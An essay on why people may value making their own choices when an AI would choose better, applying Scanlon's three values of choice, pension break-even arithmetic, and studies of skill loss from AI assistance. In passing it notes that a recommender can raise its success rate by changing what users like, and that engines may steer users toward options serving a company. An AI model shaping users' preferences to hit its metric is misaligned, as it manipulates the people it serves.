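# The value of making one's own choices when an AI would choose better

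## Three reasons to want a choice

People often want what happens to them to depend on their own choices, even when somebody else would choose well for them. Moral philosophers discuss the reasons for this as "the value of choice". T. M. Scanlon's influential *The Significance of Choice* (1986) distinguishes three. Choosing may get people what they want, it may let the result express who they are, and it may show that they are regarded as competent. Scanlon had in mind friends, decorators and experts as the alternative choosers. An AI system that recommends, selects and buys things is a harder case for his account, because it may know a person's tastes better than any friend does and choose better than the person would.

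Suppose that Joan has moved into an empty flat. She has an AI system with a record of what she bought over the past ten years and which purchases she regretted. In her last home she let it furnish the bedroom and did the living room herself, and within a year she preferred the bedroom. Assume that, for every item, Joan will like the AI's choice more than the one she would have made, by her own standards and for as long as she lives with it. The AI spends no more than she would, and Joan knows all this. What would she lose by letting it furnish the whole flat?

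Scanlon considered nearly the same case and rejected the answer that she loses only some Saturdays in showrooms. He wants to choose the furniture and pictures for his own apartment, though he grants that a decorator or an art expert might choose better. Since his example already allows for a better chooser, an AI's skill does not by itself refute him. But it does raise the question of which reasons for choosing depend on choosing well.

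### The menu, the present and the flat

The simplest of the three reasons is that choosing can help a person get a result he wants. A diner wants a dish he will enjoy, and his response to the menu usually predicts which dish that is, so he has reason to want his meal to depend on his response. Scanlon called this the "predictive" or "instrumental" value of choice, and it applies to any result that a person has reason to want, not only enjoyment. How much value a choice has in this sense depends on the chooser's knowledge and state. A diner who does not know the cuisine, or who wants to show off his French or his tolerance for hot food, predicts his own pleasure badly. The value also depends on how else the decision could be made. At an exotic restaurant with sophisticated friends, he may eat better if one of them orders. Joan's AI is like such a friend, so as far as the sofa itself goes,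 her instrumental reason now favours letting the AI pick it.

Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although he concedes that she would be better at choosing something she likes. He wants the present to reflect his feelings about her and his thoughts about the occasion. It can show that he spent time on it, remembered what she likes, and was clever enough to find something unusual. This is the representative value of choice, the value of having a result express one's own taste, judgment, feelings or attention. It is also his main reason for choosing his own pictures, and for writing his own lectures when a talented graduate student might write better ones. He cares about it even more when choosing which career to follow, where to work and how to live.

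A better chooser does not remove this reason, or at least not in the same way. The AI's sofa will suit Joan's taste, perhaps better than any she would have found herself, but it will not be the result of her own looking and deciding. A gift that matched the husband's feelings exactly would still lack his attention if his assistant had picked it. This casts doubt on the reply that a sofa expresses Joan well enough if it suits her taste, though it is less obvious whether a sofa is like a gift in this respect.

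The diner also illustrates the symbolic value of choice. He might enjoy his friends' selection more and still prefer to order for himself, because letting them order would be a public admission of how little he knows about food, wine and foreign cultures. As Scanlon explains it, choice has this value where people normally choose for themselves unless they are not competent to do so. Going without the choice then reflects a judgment, one's own or somebody else's, that one is not competent. Scanlon (2013), in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, added the case of teenagers whose mothers insist on choosing their clothes. The other two reasons apply here as well, since teenagers may know better than their mothers what they will like wearing, and their clothes express who they are. But they also have reason to feel humiliated, even if the clothes are perfect.

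Scanlon has given the second reason several names. In 1986 he called it "demonstrative" value. His 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other* called it "representative", as Voorhoeve (2007) reports in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*. In 2013 he used "representational", which he himself called slightly obscure, and in a Hong Kong lecture, *Health Care and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2019) used "expressive". The changes make little difference to the substance, but "representative" has one advantage over "demonstrative". "Demonstrative" suggests an audience, but pictures in a flat that nobody visits can still reflect the taste of the person who hung them. The instrumental reason was once also called "predictive", and the symbolic reason has kept its name throughout.

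According to the outline for the Hong Kong lecture, instrumental reasons depend on the conditions under which a person will choose, expressive reasons on the subject matter, and symbolic reasons on social conventions. Different discoveries could therefore change Joan's mind. She might learn that the AI is less reliable at choosing lamps. She might decide that furniture, unlike a career, is not something she wants to express herself through. Or she might notice that all her neighbours let an AI furnish their homes, so nobody would think less of her for doing the same.

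Scanlon did not claim that the three categories are mutually exclusive or that they cover all the value of choice, and in 2013 he was still open to adding others. The teenager's choice of clothes clearly fits more than one category, and Scanlon says that choosing one's own furniture or career may have symbolic as well as representative value. The possible gaps in the list matter more here, because a missing reason might be the one that still holds when an AI would choose better.

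Later writing suggests two other possible reasons. Walker's *Value of choice* (2020) describes a prominent view in medical ethics that people make their lives their own by choosing. This is close to representative value but perhaps not part of it, since someone could make her life her own through choices that express her rather poorly. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* takes the second reason from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held that people's mental and moral powers, like their muscles, improve only with use. On that view, a buyer who accepts a recommendation engine's choice of car may get the right car but lose a chance to exercise her judgment. One could count this as instrumental value, since better judgment is a desirable result. But then Joan's instrumental reason to choose does not disappear as fast as the sofa alone suggests, because she would be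 accepting a worse sofa now in return for better judgment later. It is fair to ask of Mill's view how much worse a sofa she should accept if the AI's judgment will always be better than hers.

### Choices one would rather not have

Each of these reasons for wanting a choice can also count against having one. The instrumental reason is the simplest case. Scanlon notes that a person who tends to choose badly when drunk is better off without the choice while drunk.

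Representative value turns negative when a person does not want the result to reflect their judgments or feelings. Scanlon imagines that a job will go either to his friend or to a stranger. He might prefer not to make the decision, so that the outcome need not show how he judges their merits, or how he weighs merit against loyalty. An extreme example comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which Sophie, a mother in a Nazi camp, has to choose which of her two children will live. Scanlon writes that it would have been better for her if the guard had chosen, because then nobody could see the result as showing that she loved one child more. The guard would not have chosen any better than Sophie, so the whole benefit would come from the choice not being hers.

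Something similar could happen in Joan's flat. Suppose each of her grandmothers left her an armchair and she has room for only one. She might be glad to have the AI choose based on the alcove's measurements, so that her aunts don't think she preferred one grandmother to the other. The AI would then be useful to her even if it chose no better than she would.

Scanlon gives no example of a choice with negative symbolic value, but one is easy to construct. If the partners in a law firm let the newest partner choose the biscuits and nothing else, being given that choice is insulting.

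In essays including "Against the Right to Die?", the philosopher J. David Velleman argues that having control over one's own death is itself a burden. If he is right, a person may carry that burden without ever using the control, so one cannot always defend an extra option by pointing out that people are free to ignore it. Sophie's case is different, because the harm comes through the choice she has to make.

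### One person's valuation and everyone's

Scanlon drew these distinctions while defending contractualism, the theory that an act is right if it is required or allowed by principles nobody could reasonably reject, supposing that everyone is well informed, under no pressure and looking for principles on which all can agree. He wanted to explain why a person's choice can make an outcome legitimate, without assuming that human choices have no outside causes. His answer was that people have good reasons to want outcomes to depend on their choices, and that they can cite those reasons in objecting to any principle or institution that denies them the opportunity.

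One can accept the three reasons but reject the theory. In the 1986 lectures, they are at first a purely personal value, which takes on moral weight only when someone bases a claim on it. In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) also narrows the theory to what people owe to each other. This leaves out other things people call moral faults, such as not caring about one's children or about developing one's talents.

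Moving from personal value to a moral claim raises the problem of whose valuation to use. Scanlon calls the value of a choice to one particular person its "fully individualized value". For Joan, this would depend on how much she cares about having these alternatives, about which of them comes about, and about her own response settling it, as well as on how skilfully she will choose. It is the value she should put on the choice beforehand, given her values and propensities, and it may differ from the value she does put on it, since she might, for example, overrate her eye for colour.

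Arguments about rules and institutions can rarely use values of this kind, because nobody knows them. They use what Scanlon calls "normalized value", a rough valuation of whole categories of choice that people accept as a fair starting point. On this valuation, it is very important to be able to choose what one wears and whom one lives with, and much less important to be able to choose what other people wear or eat. These arguments rely on the valuation even though some people would disagree with it, and they also assume that people have normal foresight, self-control and self-understanding. Individual valuations can differ widely, as they do with seat belts. Some drivers count the threat of a fine, or even a brief warning buzzer, as a significant loss of freedom. Scanlon finds the loss trivial and thinks the constrained choice is more valuable than the unconstrained one.

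Scanlon regards giving everybody the choice, and letting those who do not care ignore it, as a partial solution at best. Having a choice is a good that people value differently, and so is being able to decide whether to have that choice.

By 1998 Scanlon was appealing instead to "generic reasons", which people have because of certain general characteristics. Voorhoeve reports two grounds for relying on them. Not every preference or project gives a person a moral claim on others, and finding out everyone's particular needs is too burdensome. Voorhoeve doubts that the second ground justifies relying on them. In Scanlon's example of a town that must move hazardous waste, officials could use data that governments routinely gather on how a population responds to different warnings.

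An AI with detailed information about its user further weakens the argument from cost. Using ten years of Joan's purchases, it could estimate how much more choosing a sofa matters to her than to a neighbour who cares little about furniture. That would make individualized value practical to use for the first time in many ordinary matters. It would not weaken the other ground, because a housing authority could know exactly how strongly each tenant feels about sofas and still reasonably deny that strong feelings entitle a tenant to a share of everyone else's rent.

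### Having a choice and making one

Scanlon builds his account on the fact that "choice" can mean either something a person does or a situation a person is in. The Hong Kong outline defines having a choice as being in a position where the outcome depends on how one responds to the alternatives under certain conditions. Making a choice means selecting one of the alternatives, and a person can have a choice without making one.

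In an example from Scanlon's 2013 essay, the owners of a gym that is closing notify members that they will give the contents of the lockers to charity unless members collect them by April 1. Scanlon plans to fetch his shoes and tennis racquet the following week, but forgets. He never decided to give them away, but the owners may still dispose of them, and an important part of their justification is that he had the choice. Scanlon uses the example to argue against the view that choices change what people owe each other only by expressing the chooser's will, since that view would require the owners to keep his things.

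Software often creates situations like this. Suppose the AI messages Joan on Monday with a picture of a sofa that will ship on Friday unless she objects. She means to look at the picture but forgets, so she gets the sofa without having chosen it, even though she had a choice.

How much Joan has missed depends on why she wanted the choice. A choice seems to have representative value only if she actually makes it. A sofa that arrived because she forgot an email reflects her taste only through the AI's model of it, and doesn't reflect her attention at all. Walker says something similar about instrumental value: if patients should choose because they are the best judges of their own interests, they must actually choose to get the benefit. That is right about the benefit of their knowledge, but a right to object can protect someone who hardly ever uses it, because she can still reject the one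 sofa in fifty that is a disaster. Joan would have had that protection if she had looked.

On Walker's reading, symbolic value requires only the opportunity to choose. A patient may not care which of two very similar antibiotics he gets, and may trust his doctor to know better, but still want the doctor to offer him the choice. Once he has the offer, he can let the doctor decide without losing standing.

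This fits the clinic well but not Scanlon's diner, who is free to order. He wants to be seen ordering because handing the menu to a friend would reveal that he needs help. Scanlon's 2013 definition covers both situations: relying on others for choices that people like oneself normally make can count against one's standing, and being refused such choices is worse. Whether handing over a choice lowers someone's standing depends on how others interpret it. Patients often defer to doctors, so deferring reveals little about them. A grown man who lets his mother pick his shirts is more likely to lose standing, even if he asked her to.

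### Four things an AI may do

An AI can be involved in Joan's decision in at least four ways, and each leaves her with something different, so "letting the AI choose" is too broad a description.

The AI may advise her, recommending a sofa and perhaps giving reasons. What arrives still depends on her response, so she has the choice and, if she answers, makes it. People may want something from an adviser other than the right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants said which of several AI advisers they would consult about a dilemma. They picked the one that shared their reasons but favoured a different decision in 40% of cases, the one that agreed with them on both in 31%, and the one that reached their decision for other reasons in 29%. Participants with no preference would have picked each about a third of the time, so the preference is modest.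 It also concerns whom people would ask, not whose advice they would follow. Still, it suggests that some people use an adviser to test a decision they regard as theirs, because the result is hard to explain if they only want to be told the best option.

The AI may draw up a shortlist. Out of four thousand sofas, it shows Joan three, and she picks one. The outcome depends on her response, but only within the limits the AI has set. If she can open the full catalogue whenever she likes, the shortlist is close to advice. Otherwise, the AI has already made most of the decision, and she may not notice, because choosing from three sofas feels much like choosing from all of them.

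An AI may predict which sofa Joan would choose, or which she would like best. These differ in her case because, by stipulation, the AI's picks please her more than her own do. A system that predicted her choice perfectly and bought that sofa would therefore get her the worse one. But she would have ended up with the same sofa if nobody had interfered, and some people will think that result more respectful. Neither prediction affects what she gets until somebody acts on it. They might leave it in a file, use it to draw up a shortlist, or substitute it for her answer.

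Finally, the AI may decide which sofa arrives. Joan may have asked for this, or her landlord may have arranged it without asking her. Symbolically, these are very different, even if the same sofa arrives. If she can send the sofa back, she still has a choice about whether to live with it, though not about which sofas are delivered. If she can't, she has at most made the earlier choice to put the AI in charge.

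## Choosing as a way to get good results

Scanlon calls the instrumental value of a choice conditional, because it depends on the chooser's knowledge and state, and relative, because it depends on how else the decision could be made. An AI system that chooses better than Joan therefore lowers the instrumental value of her own choices, even if she is as well informed and as sober as before.

### A break-even calculation

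Suppose Joan's employer offers five pension plans. The one that best serves her aims is worth 100 to her, and each of the others is worth 40. When she studies the brochures herself, she finds the best plan 70% of the time, while her AI finds it 90% of the time. The expected value of each way of choosing is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

- Joan chooses: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82
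- The AI chooses: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94

Joan can expect 82 if she chooses her own plan. If her employer would otherwise assign her one at random, she could expect 52, so choosing is worth 30 to her. If the AI would otherwise pick, she could expect 94, so choosing leaves her 12 worse off. She is equally good at reading brochures in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the plan would be picked if she didn't choose.

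So Joan should choose alone only if her other reasons for choosing are worth more than 12 in total. That seems a lot for a pension, since few people choose an index fund to express themselves, though it might be very little for an anniversary present. Economists have measured what people will pay to make a decision themselves, but the threshold depends only on the stakes and the two success rates: (100 − 40) × (0.9 − 0.7) = 12. If the other four plans were worth 90 instead of 40, the threshold would be 2, and the AI's higher success rate would hardly matter. If Joan read the brochures after a sleepless night and found the best plan only half the time, the threshold would be 24.

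Joan could also share the work with the AI. Suppose it cuts the five plans to two, she picks between them, and she gets the best plan about 87% of the time. Her expected value is then 92, and the threshold falls from 12 to 2. Many people who would not give up 12 to pick their own pension might give up 2.

Joan could also let the AI pick and keep the power to overrule it, which is harder to assess. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, the expected value falls back to 82. In 100 such decisions the AI is right 90 times and wrong 10 times, so she has nine times as many good picks to spoil as bad ones to fix. If she fixes six of the bad picks and spoils only two of the good ones, the expected value rises to 96.4, which is higher than if the AI chose alone. She then has an instrumental reason to stay involved, even though she is the worse chooser. But this requires her to recognise when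 her own pick is better, and a 70% success rate does not show that she can.

Even if a choice has negative instrumental value for someone, that alone does not entitle anyone else to take it away. In discussing laws that restrict people's freedom for their own good, Scanlon treats weak instrumental value as one condition among several. He also looks for a likely loss that is very serious, a choice with little representative value, and a tendency to choose badly so widespread that the law does not single out any group as inferior.

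### Mill on who knows best

John Stuart Mill gave the classic instrumental defence of leaving people to choose. He argued that each person is the one most interested in his own well-being and knows far more about his feelings and circumstances than anybody else can. Outsiders who interfere have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true of most people but not of him. Mill compared the problem to buying boots, since a man cannot get a pair that fits unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from.

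An AI with ten years of a person's records can tailor its recommendations to her. In *Brave New World?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) calls such systems "Choice Engines". The user provides information about herself and her preferences, and the engine returns one or more recommendations. Someone buying a laptop might specify a price under $1,200, a weight under three pounds and eight hours of battery life. The engine may only list options, or it may steer the user toward some of them. A moderately paternalistic engine would put extra clicks and "are you sure" questions in front of, say, pension plans with high fees, and a highly paternalistic one would block them.

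How far Mill's complaint applies to such an engine depends on how much information it has about the user. In 2024 Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and asked which breed to get. It listed eight breeds. He thought the answer was excellent, although the golden retriever came first and he likes Labradors best. With only two facts about him, ChatGPT could offer little more than general presumptions about suburban dog lovers. Joan's AI has much more information about her.

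People can also know themselves well and still choose badly. Sunstein puts much of this down to present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to later costs and benefits. He cites a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues in which car buyers in the United States treated a dollar of future fuel costs, already discounted at 4% a year, as equivalent to 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. A buyer at the bottom of that range would refuse to pay $2,000 extra for a car that saved $8,000 in fuel, even if she knew exactly how much she drove.

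In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) reads both Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek as basing their case for freedom of choice on what choosers know. If a system knows more than Joan about her options, her biases and what she will want next year, that case for letting her choose gets weaker. Sunstein does not conclude that she should lose the choice, because people care about different things and a personalised engine can help each of them while leaving them free to ignore it. He also wants legal safeguards, since self-interested or badly informed people may run the engines.

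That last worry means more of Mill's argument still holds than it may seem. Mill made claims about both knowledge and interest, and better data affects only the first. A pension company that knew everything about Joan could use that knowledge to sell her the plan with the highest fees. So the 90% in the break-even calculation has to be the rate at which the AI finds the plan that is best for Joan, not for the company, and she may have trouble checking that it is.

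### The argument from practice

In his reply for the Cosmos Institute, Brendan McCord accuses Sunstein of using only half of Mill's argument. Sunstein himself remarks that the words of *On Liberty* are about knowledge "but the music is romantic", yet McCord thinks he uses only the argument about knowledge and leaves out Mill's point that judgment needs exercise. On McCord's account, accepting one recommendation does no harm, but after a decade of accepting them a person would no longer be much good at deciding when to opt out, even though she would still be free to. Her standards might also drift towards the engine's.

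This argument is still instrumental, so it can be included in Joan's calculation. (Mill also valued developed judgment for its own sake, which is a different argument.) Suppose that choosing her own plan this year would raise her success rate from 70% to 72% in every later year. Each later choice would then be worth 1.2 more, so ten of them would make up for the 12 she gives up now.

But they make up for it only if she makes those later choices herself. If next year's AI still finds the best plan 90% of the time, she will do better to use it again, and her improved skill will go unused. Practice helps where the AI is missing or compromised, or where the skill carries over to decisions that no AI makes better. So McCord's case depends heavily on another point in the Cosmos Institute essay, that people used to deferring to an honest engine are the least able to notice when a dishonest one exploits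 them. Joan's skill would then be valuable even if she rarely used it to choose a pension, because it would help her notice when an AI was exploiting her.

The Cosmos Institute essay cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school students who practiced with ChatGPT scored 48% higher on the practice assignments but 17% lower on exams taken without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a result from the same research that the essay omits, which is that a tutor designed to guide students through the problems largely removed the harm. The paper also warns that such experiments do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

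A larger set of experiments gives a better estimate of the immediate effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited 354 people in the United States to solve 15 fraction problems online. A randomly selected group had an assistant built on GPT-5 for the first 12. The researchers had given the assistant the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems, of which this group solved 57% and skipped 20%. People who had worked alone throughout solved 74% of those problems and skipped 11%.

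The first experiment probably exaggerates the gap. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could reach 3 by copying from the AI. To address this, they ran a second experiment with 667 people and excluded participants based on a short test beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could be chance. Six percentage points is the better estimate, but it comes from a session of about 15 minutes with no reward for correct answers. It could reflect annoyance at losing the assistant as much as any loss of ability.

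How people used the assistant seems to matter too. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly used it to get answers later solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by the control group, which had no AI. This may favor using AI as a tutor, but participants chose for themselves how to use it. The few who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89%. Since they had worked unaided, as the control group had, their higher score presumably reflects what sort of people they were. The same may be true of part of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers. Liu and colleagues say that these comparisons need not be causal.

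Other studies show a similar pattern. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked a simulated AI for help more often when the penalty for asking was smaller, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. According to a review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin found that professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz about it, without finishing their work significantly faster. By contrast, Contractor and Reyes found in a supervised experiment with 211 people that access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In these last two experiments, people who had the AI explain things kept or gained the most skill, while those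 who had it do the work kept or gained the least. But participants again chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain this result.

Evidence from working life is thinner. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a study of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. Critics replied that the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study covered only nineteen doctors. The number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly either, though a drop would be expected if the doctors had become worse at finding them.

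There is fair evidence that people who let an AI do a task learn less about it, but very little evidence about what happens over McCord's decade. These studies also don't cover everything Mill meant. Fraction problems have right answers, but Mill was also talking about discerning what one wants, and somebody can forget how to subtract fractions without forgetting whether she likes velvet. Joan's pension is somewhere in between, since choosing it takes both arithmetic and some idea of how she wants to live at seventy.

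If McCord is right about practice, though, the studies suggest that Joan could ask her AI to explain how the plans differ, then choose from its shortlist. She would lose 2 instead of 12 and get some of the practice. This would not help much if she always took the top plan.

### When neither option is better

The calculation assumed that each plan has a value and that somebody could in principle rank them. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, calls choices of this kind "easy", even if they take a lot of thought. AI saves time and improves accuracy in these choices. It can find options a person would have missed, estimate how likely each result is, and predict what she will enjoy. Villiger warns that a recommender system can also improve its success rate by changing what the user likes. If a streaming service keeps suggesting the same type of film, its subscribers may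 come to like that type. Its success rate could then rise without the service getting better at finding films they already wanted.

Some choices may have no best option for an AI to find. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues for this in "Hard Choices" (2017), and Kozlovski's *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (2023) illustrates it with a choice between working as a musician and working as an accountant. Suppose that music offers more artistic pleasure, accountancy offers more financial security, and nothing else matters. Someone might reasonably judge that neither job is better overall. If the jobs were equally good, an extra $500 a year for the accountant should settle the matter, but it often wouldn't. So neither job is better, and they aren't equal either. Chang calls such options "on a par".

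Chang rejects the objection that one job really is better and the person just doesn't know which. Her argument uses a smaller example, which Goodman (2021) describes in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. A diner has tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and all that matters is how good they taste to her. Neither tastes better. Whipped cream would improve the pie, but the pie with cream still would not taste better than the sorbet. Chang argues that ignorance cannot explain the difficulty, since the diner is the authority on how things taste to her.

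This is persuasive if people have that authority. Perhaps they don't, at least for small differences, and the diner slightly prefers the sorbet without being able to tell. An AI with enough data could then discover that preference, and there would again be an instrumental reason to let it choose. If Chang is right, the diner has no hidden preference for an AI to discover. Villiger notes that philosophers have also explained hard choices by vagueness, or by values that nobody can compare at all.

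Parity would also be a problem for the way AI systems learn. As Goodman explains, machine learning needs a function that turns each result into a single number, and of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal. Such a function can't represent parity as a fourth relation. Also, two options that are each on a par with a third may not be on a par with each other. Pie with cream may be on a par with sorbet, and sorbet with plain pie, yet pie with cream is clearly better than plain pie.

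An AI also couldn't tell from Joan's past behaviour which of her choices were hard. Villiger gives the example of someone for whom tennis and soccer are on a par, and who commits herself to tennis. She will choose tennis again next time, just as she would if she had always preferred it. An AI that learned from her record would rank tennis first and miss that she could just as reasonably have taken up soccer. Villiger suggests programming systems to flag likely cases of parity, for instance where the options serve different kinds of value and neither is better overall.

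Chang thinks people can still choose rationally between options that are on a par. They can commit to one option by putting their will behind some feature of it, which creates a new reason to choose it. Or they can "drift", picking one without committing to anything. Kozlovski concludes that people should not delegate hard choices to AI, because they would give up the power to decide what sort of person to be. Villiger is less opposed to using AI for these choices. Someone torn between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher can talk it over with a chatbot, come across a reason she had not considered, and make it her own. If she just asks which career to pick and follows the answer, she has not committed to anything. Someone who only wants to drift can use the AI to pick, just as they could flip a coin.

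None of this restores Joan's instrumental advantage. If two careers really are on a par, neither she nor the AI can choose better than the other. Kozlovski's reason for making the choice oneself concerns authorship, which is closer to representative value. The AI could also help Joan a lot before the reasons run out. It could find forty jobs, discard the thirty-eight that are worse for her, and forecast what the remaining two would pay. It might even find a job that decides the question, and Kozlovski allows that an accounting job of ten hours a week could do so.

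### When the choice changes the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul describes another kind of choice, in which Joan could not fill in the 100 and the 40. Paul argues that nobody knows what it is like to be a parent before becoming one, so nobody knows beforehand how much they will value living that life. Paul calls such experiences transformative. They may also change a person's aims, which were supposed to supply the numbers. Someone who loves going out may find, as a parent, that she would rather stay home for a game night.

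Villiger doubts that asking people who already have children would be enough to solve the problem, even though an AI could consult far more of them than Joan could. One parent's utility of 80 need not mean the same as another's, because utility scales have no common zero or unit. Ratings such as "liked" or "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may use the words differently. Nor could an AI rely on what people chose, as a film service does, because those who chose to have children did not know what they were choosing either. How parenthood changes someone also depends partly on which child they have.

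A more personal system might use Joan's messages, her diary and the number of baby videos she watches. But the number of videos predicts nothing about parenthood without a generalisation drawn from other people, such as that those who watch more of them enjoy parenthood more. According to Villiger, the prediction therefore either concerns parenthood but reflects the values of people like Joan, or reflects Joan's own values but concerns something other than parenthood.

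This seems too strong as an objection to using the prediction to get good results. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is based entirely on data from other days, and people are right to take an umbrella when it predicts rain if such forecasts are usually accurate. If the system reliably predicted how satisfied new parents would be, Joan would likewise have an instrumental reason to take its predictions into account, whatever data it generalised from. Villiger's doubts about whether anyone could collect the data to build such a system are more convincing.

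Villiger also identifies a problem that would remain even if the predictions were accurate. Suppose the AI correctly predicts that Joan would be very happy with a child by the standards she would have as a mother, but that the same life would be a disappointment by her present standards. Decision theory does not specify how much weight each set of standards should get, and philosophers who have proposed answers disagree. Joan would not gain any special insight into this by making the decision herself, because she would have the same forecast as the AI, which does not settle the weighting.

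## How a choice expresses the person who makes it

When an AI would choose better than Joan, she loses most of her instrumental reason to pick her own sofa, but she may keep her representative reason. Scanlon wants his furniture, his pictures and even his lectures "to be produced by and reflect" his own taste, imagination and powers of analysis. A sofa chosen by an AI could reflect Joan's taste even though she did nothing to produce the choice. What she loses by letting the AI choose depends on whether she has reason to want her taste to produce the choice as well as be reflected in it.

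### Fitting a person and expressing her

A result fits a person if it matches what she is like, and it expresses her if it also comes from her in the right way. Whether fit is enough depends on which of her traits she wants the result to show. The traits Scanlon lists include the value a person attaches to various aims, and her knowledge, awareness, memory, imagination and skill.

Suppose a husband gives his wife a blue bowl like one she admired in a shop in Lisbon four years ago. If he remembered the bowl and tracked down another, the present shows memory, attention and some skill at finding things. If his AI found her remark in an old message and ordered the bowl, the present shows none of these, because he did not use them. It may still fit him perfectly, since he is the sort of man who would want to give it. Similarly, if an AI stocks a wine lover's cellar with exactly the bottles he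 would have praised, he may know everything about them, but he did not use that knowledge to choose them.

A choice can reflect a person's taste and priorities even when an AI makes it. A room can suit Joan's taste no matter who furnished it. If she would rather spend money on a good bed than on the hallway, the AI can divide the budget accordingly, and a visitor could correctly infer her priorities from the furniture.

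A person who lets an AI choose may still express care, depending on whether care means wanting things to go well or taking trouble over them. A father who lets a specialist choose his daughter's treatment doesn't care about her any less, since she needs him to want the best treatment for her. But a wife opening an anniversary present may be glad mainly that her husband took trouble over it, which an AI can't do for him.

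If the AI furnishes Joan's living room, the room will fit her taste and priorities but show none of her attention or skill. That is enough if she only wanted a home that suits her.

### The argument and its premises

One can set out the case for thinking that Joan loses something as follows:

1. People have reason to want some results to express them.
2. A result expresses a person only if it came about through that person's own exercise of the relevant trait.
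3. An AI's pick does not come about in that way.
4. So people lose something when an AI picks such a result for them, even if its pick is better.

Joan may lose something by letting the AI choose her sofa, but she may still be right to let it if the better sofa is worth more to her than what she loses.

One objection to premise 1 is that people want their belongings to express them only out of vanity. Scanlon rather invites this objection, since he hopes that his present will show his imagination and skill. But suppose a husband's assistant chose the present and nobody will ever find out. If the husband is vain, he has everything he wanted, because everyone believes he chose it. If he wanted to give his wife an hour's thought, he has not done so, and he knows it. The objection therefore counts against wanting the credit, but much less against wanting the thought to be real. It is more troubling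 for Joan's sofa, which is not a gift.

The recipient of a gift may care only about the gift. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), a study of AI-assisted romantic messages, reports that partners who learned about the AI did not all object. Their reactions seemed to depend less on the AI itself than on whether they saw evidence of care and effort, or a sign that the sender had handed off something he should have said himself. That suggests many recipients do care about more than the words. If a wife really doesn't, her husband has less reason to choose her present himself, because he wanted his choice to mean something to her. If he still insisted on choosing a worse present, he would be doing it mostly for his own benefit. But the reason to choose does not depend entirely on the recipient. A widow choosing flowers for her husband's grave can't please him with them, but she might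 hate to have a subscription service choose them for her.

Premise 2 is harder to defend, because fit sometimes seems to be all that matters. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that using AI might distort people's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. In one hypothetical example, somebody who values a local forest has no time to write a public comment on a plan to clear it, so she asks an AI to draft one. They count her action as misaligned with her values if the comment fails to reflect her position. By that standard, a comment that reflected her position accurately would be fine, even if the AI wrote every word. This seems right for public comments, whose purpose is to tell officials what people think.

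It seems less right for personal messages. Sharma and colleagues also found users who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, using phrases like "it wasn't me". That phrase is ambiguous, which weakens the argument. It could mean that the message was unlike them, which is a complaint about fit, or that it was exactly like them but not theirs. Another phrase, "I should have listened to my own intuition", sounds more like a complaint about fit.

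A better defence of premise 2 starts from coincidence. Suppose Joan visits a stranger's flat and, by pure chance, it contains everything she would have loved to own. The flat suits her, but it doesn't express her, because it has no connection with her. Philosophers who ask when an action expresses someone's "real self" have tried to describe this missing connection. According to Chandra Sripada's account, as *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* summarises it, an action expresses the real self if and only if one of the things the person cares about is among the motives that decisively, and non-deviantly, influence it. "Non-deviantly" excludes cases where the motive causes the action in a freakish way. If a man's love for his wife makes his hands shake so badly that he knocks a bowl off a shelf and has to buy it, his love caused the purchase, but the purchase does not express it.

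Premise 2 needs some loosening, though, because the relevant exercise can be adopting something as well as making it. Many couples marry in the words of an old prayer book, and people in love send each other poems by strangers. They did not write the words, but they recognise them as right and mean them, and that is enough to express what they feel. A man who reads an AI's draft, sees that it is exactly what he means and sends it is doing much the same, although the recipient may think he wrote it, which nobody thinks of a groom using the prayer book.

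Premise 3 is less obvious than it looks, because Joan's AI learned its model of her from ten years of purchases and regrets, and she exercised her taste in all of them. Its pick therefore arguably comes about through her taste. In Sripada's terms, what she cares about does decisively influence which sofa arrives, and the dispute is over whether influence that passes through a statistical model is deviant.

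Cao (2026) argues in *What Makes Creation Human?* that a system may have data showing that someone used to like blue, but not why she now has reason to use blue in this particular work. Cao also describes a loop in which the system predicts from past preferences, the user accepts the result, and her acceptance becomes more data, so the system gets better at repeating her past. This is a good objection to many recommendation systems, but a weaker one to Joan's AI. By stipulation, it picks things she will like for as long as she lives with them, so its pick can't be out of date. If the pick still falls short of expressing her, the reason has to be that her taste only supplied the data, and she never used that taste to judge anything in this room.

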